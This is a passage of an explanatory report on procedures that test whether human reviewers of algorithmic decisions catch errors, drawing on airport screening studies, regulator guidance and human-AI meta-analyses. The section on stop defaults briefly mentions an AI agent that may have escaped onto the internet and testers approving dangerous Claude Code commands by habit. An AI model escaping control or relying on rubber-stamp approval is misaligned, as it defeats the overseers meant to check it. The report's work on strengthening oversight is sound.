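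## Review procedures that make oversight testable

An organisation can give its reviewers the knowledge and authority that the law requires and still not know whether they catch errors. Several procedures would help it find out, or give reviewers a better chance of catching errors. The table shows the estimated time each would take the agency in the worked example, assuming that its 585 alerts arrive in one month, a full review takes six minutes and a short note takes one.

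| Procedure | Failure it addresses | Extra work each month |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before seeing the score | Anchoring on the score | About 10 hours |
| Have a second person review every alert independently | One reviewer's oversights | 58.5 hours, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Plant 50 known errors | Ignorance of how many errors reviewers catch | 5 hours, plus time to prepare them |
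| Review a tenth of the unflagged cases | Problems that the score missed | 94 hours |
| Write a reason for every decision | Approving without reading | About 10 hours |
| Limit the cases per reviewer | Haste and fatigue | None, but the queue may need more staff |
| Stop the activity until someone clears it | Harm while an alert waits | Little, but harmless activities have to wait |

### Judging before seeing the score

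The agency can hide the score until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. The reviewer then sees the score and can change the decision. If the correct decision later becomes known, the agency can count how often reviewers changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the score, and how often they corrected a mistake.

This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they decide so that they think the case through instead of relying on a quick impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30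 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 percent, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing answered about 67 percent of questions correctly, compared with 72 percent for those who saw the suggestion at once. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong in fewer than about a fifth of cases. It could still be worthwhile if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good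 advice.

The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a simple delay. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse on the questions the AI got wrong, so an agency that chose its review screen based on staff preference might well choose a bad one.

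### A second independent reader

A second reader helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. Suppose that 100 recommendations are wrong and each reader catches 60 of them. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84. But if nothing in the file reveals 30 of the errors, and each reader catches 60 of the other 70, together they catch only about 69. The agency then pays for twice as much reading to catch about nine more errors than one reader would.

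The readers also have to work separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool, recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, with a formal way to resolve disagreements. Adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's flight simulator study, but her crews worked side by side and did not record separate decisions.

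Disagreements between independent readers reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two readers give different yes-or-no answers in 10 percent of cases, one of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 5 percent. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because two readers who both copy the score will always agree, even when it is wrong.

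### Planting errors in the queue

Airports regularly test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who notices it presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was planted. Planting threats also makes them less rare, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion by Broadbent of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

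In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. But screeners found 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. The planted images were therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find.

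Suppose the benefits agency plants 50 known errors in a month's queue. Each is a fictitious claimant whom the score wrongly flags for fraud and whose file contains evidence of the mistake, such as a payroll record with someone else's date of birth. If a reviewer catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 73 percent. If the reviewer catches 35 the next month, the agency can't tell whether the reviewer improved or was lucky. It would need about 370 planted errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

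Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, provided the images were difficult enough. They recommend a higher standard of reliability if a poor result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Meeting that standard took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the period.

The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for differences between planted and real errors. Suppose 40 of the agency's 50 planted errors were mismatched records, and the reviewer caught 28 of them. The other 10 involved unusual but legal working arrangements, and the reviewer caught 2. If only one in five real errors is a mismatched record and the rest involve unusual arrangements, the same reviewer would catch about 30 percent of real errors, far below the bottom of the interval. The agency could use successful appeals to estimate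 the mix of real errors, but it can't plant kinds of error it hasn't thought of.

The agency should also include fictitious claimants whom the score correctly marks for fraud, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 errors. With both sets of cases, the agency could measure the reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate and use them to calculate sensitivity. Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity for bag screeners, because screeners often stop a bag for an ordinary reason, such as too much liquid, and the records did not separate these bags from false alarms.

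People may also learn to spot the tests. Earlier research at an international airport found that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. The hit rate at the airport in Buser's study rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had seen the same images before. If screeners see planted threats much more often than real ones, they may also assume that a bag is safe when they learn that a suspicious item in it was not planted.

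EDPS recommends planting errors only where this would not impair reviewers' work or affect members of the public. The agency would therefore have to remove its fictitious claimants before anyone acted on their cases. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Both are recommendations, and the evidence from airports may not apply to reviewers who read files.

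### Checking cases the system did not flag

Planted alerts can't reveal the ten real problems in the worked example that the score never flagged. Somebody has to review cases without an alert to find those. The EDPS suggests checking a fixed share of past decisions, such as 10 percent, including favourable and unfavourable ones.

If the agency reviewed a random tenth of the 9,415 unflagged cases, about 942, it would expect to find one of the ten missed problems and would have about a 35 percent chance of finding none. If it found none, it could be 95 percent confident only that the unflagged cases contained fewer than 30 real problems. It would probably find more by concentrating on cases just below the threshold, but it would still need some random checks, because a fault can give a dangerous case a very low score, as happened in Allegheny.

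Sampling requires far fewer checks when errors are common. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, one setup would have sent only 0.9 percent of its outputs to a reviewer. By the human coders' standard, 68.7 percent of the rest were correct. Someone who checked 50 of the unflagged outputs would expect to find about 16 errors and would quickly see that the review rule was failing.

### Reasons for approvals as well as overrides

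ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers automated recruitment, describes how a manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but reject a low-scoring candidate with a click. ICO considers that rejection solely automated. If the employer asked for reasons only when managers disagreed with the score, managers would not have to explain these rejections.

Requiring reasons for approvals would also remove the incentive to approve just to avoid paperwork. Reviewers might still approve because they expect more blame for a wrong override.

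A written reason can easily become a formality, as with the clinicians who chose a stock reply to close an alert. It is more useful if it states something a supervisor can check, such as that the date of birth on the payroll record matches the claimant's. The supervisor can then open a sample of files and see whether the stated reasons are true. Some experiments have found that people make fewer errors when they expect to answer for their accuracy, so expecting these checks might also reduce reviewers' errors. To save time, the agency could ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after the reviewer has decided.

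### Limits on cases per reviewer

The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' performance declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport in Buser's study, screeners usually moved to another position after about 20 minutes.

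Reading benefit files is different from watching X-rays, so the agency shouldn't simply copy these times. It could plant errors early and late in a shift to see when reviewers begin to miss more of them. Any limit also has to fit the staff available. At 25 alerts a day, one person would need more than 23 working days to clear the 585 alerts, more than most months have. The agency would then have to hire someone, raise the threshold or leave alerts unread.

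### Stopping unless someone clears it

Every review system has a default outcome if the reviewer does nothing. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. If reviewers are absent or too busy, a default like this delays the activity instead of letting a possible danger continue.

Applying this to every alert would be a mistake. The Dutch tax authorities also stopped first, suspending a family's childcare payments as soon as the model selected it. If the agency in the worked example did the same with all 585 alerts, 495 people who had done nothing wrong would lose money while they waited for a review. A sensible default is the outcome that is easier to undo, which usually means stopping an AI agent that may have escaped onto the internet but continuing payments that a family relies on for income.

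A stop also does little good if people clear it by habit, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done with most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code. An organisation that stops activities by default should record how long each stop lasts and how many of the cleared activities later proved harmful.

The EDPS also recommends that reviewers have the authority to halt a whole system, without fear of reprisal, when they suspect a general fault. This might have helped in Allegheny, where workers dealt with wrong scores one family at a time. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give overseers a stop button or a similar way to interrupt the system. A stop button would be hard to use at a hotline that couldn't screen calls without the score, so the agency also needs a way to screen calls without the score.

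### When people and AI do worse together

These procedures may improve human review without making it better than the score alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

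The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people were 55 percent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate, and the two together reached 69 percent. With pictures of birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI was again 73 percent accurate, and the two together reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

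These findings are closely relevant to sign-off because in more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Tasks that required choosing between fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while creative tasks showed a gain that could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it is against the better performer in each experiment, who may partly have been lucky. Most of the experiments also used tasks designed by researchers, which may leave out evidence that professionals have.

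More capable AI does not seem to have solved the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of results that included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step, so the exact figures need some caution.

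Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only an association, but it fits the case for having a caseworker collect facts the model lacks instead of judging its conclusion. A better model might also make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

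### Testing review before relying on it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes that agencies must show that human oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first justify using the algorithm at all. It would then test how people use it, first with members of the public, then with the professionals who would do the job. It would publish the results, seek approval from the public or a democratically accountable body, and keep monitoring the reviewers after adoption.

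The meta-analyses support putting the burden of proof on the agency, since a person working with AI does worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also support testing each system separately, because nearly all of the variation between results in the 2024 analysis reflected real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular office.

Green would require evidence that an algorithm improves human decisions and that people can oversee it, but this test also needs a comparison with the algorithm alone. The hotel review system would pass the first part, because people improved from 55 to 69 percent with the AI's help. But the AI alone scored 73 percent, so adding a person made the decisions worse. To find out whether review helps, an agency has to compare people alone, the score alone and the two together on the same kind of case.

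Such a test could be expensive. If the groups reviewed different cases, each group would need about 2,000 cases to give the agency an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 69 and 73 percent. The agency would also need to know the right answer in every case, which may be impossible at a child welfare hotline.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare this kind of testing with checklists in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist takes few resources, but an auditor can confirm that reviewers have training and a stop button without learning whether they catch errors. Experiments can measure this, but they require specialists, and the agency may have to repeat them when it updates the system or changes its staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt.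 Planted errors could serve as a continuing check that takes fewer resources than experiments, though they would not show whether reviewers using the score do better than the score alone.

### Removing the review step

If good tests show that reviewers add nothing, there is a strong case for removing them. Green thinks a trustworthy algorithm could make a decision mostly or entirely by itself if the decision needs little discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, he would have people decide without it. Either arrangement could be better than asking someone to approve scores they have no way to judge.

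The agency in the worked example would save 58.5 hours a month, which it could spend on appeals or unflagged cases. Managers could no longer point to a signature as proof that somebody had checked. In the EU, the people affected might also gain a right to an explanation, although the agency would need a legal basis for deciding automatically.

A high agreement rate is not enough reason to remove reviewers. Even a good test covers only the conditions when it was run. Reviewers who add nothing while a score works properly may become valuable if a software fault corrupts it, as in Allegheny. But they may lose the skill to take over if they rarely decide cases themselves, and the 2026 meta-analysis could not measure such long-term effects. EDPS recommends periodically testing how well people decide without the system, which would show whether they could still take over.

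### Keeping a person for other reasons

An agency may have good reasons to keep a person in the process even if accuracy suffers slightly. The law may require one, or the decision may involve mercy or competing values, which accuracy figures don't measure. The people affected may also want someone to appeal to. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, it can be more useful to ask whether AI improves on a person alone.

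The reasons for human review don't all support a signature on every case. If the purpose is to let people contest mistakes, the agency should measure how often it reverses wrong decisions and how long people wait. A claimant who has lost her income may get more help from an official who can restore it the same day than from one who approved the score before she knew the score existed.
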